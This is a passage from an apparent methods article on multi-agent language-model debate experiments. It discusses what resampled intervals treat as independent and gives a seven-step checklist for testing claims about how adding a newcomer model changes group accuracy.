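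Resampling questions shows how the same groups might do on other questions of the same kind, but not whether another newcomer would have the same effect. To test that, the experimenter has to run many groups and resample them, as *Beyond Symmetric Agents* does with its 80 mixed groups of three.

The resulting interval for the gap between debate and vote treats the questions as fixed, so it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of questions. The second set of questions gave nearly the same gap, which is a useful check. The groups also aren't fully independent, because 19 models fill 240 slots. Each model appears in about 13 groups on average, so one unusual model can affect all the groups it is in. A fuller analysis would resample both questions and groups, and check whether the result holds when any one model is left out.

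Experiments that test only one newcomer in each setting can't show what a different newcomer would do. Nilayam and colleagues' 1,319 GSM8K questions give a fairly precise estimate for Gemma-2B joining two Llama-1B members, but adding thousands more questions wouldn't remove this limitation.

### A checklist for composition effects

It makes sense to check a claimed effect in the following order, because a problem in the early steps can make the later ones irrelevant.

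1. List everything that differs between the groups, including ability, prompts, labels and response limits. If several things changed together, the result can't isolate one of them.
2. Check that the same members' answers count in both groups and that the starting questions are the same. A strong newcomer can otherwise improve the average just by being included.
3. Look for empty or unreadable answers in each condition, and find out how the script chooses an answer when a response contains several.
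4. Compare the changes with a no-peer control that uses the same instruction and shows members their own earlier answers.
5. Separate changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another. For corrections, also check how often a peer had the right answer.
6. If the claim is about the group's answer, compare it with a vote over equally many independent answers. For mixed groups this should be a roster-matched vote.
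7. Check what the interval treats as independent. Questions are the right unit for a claim about one particular group, but a claim about a type of newcomer also needs several different newcomers.
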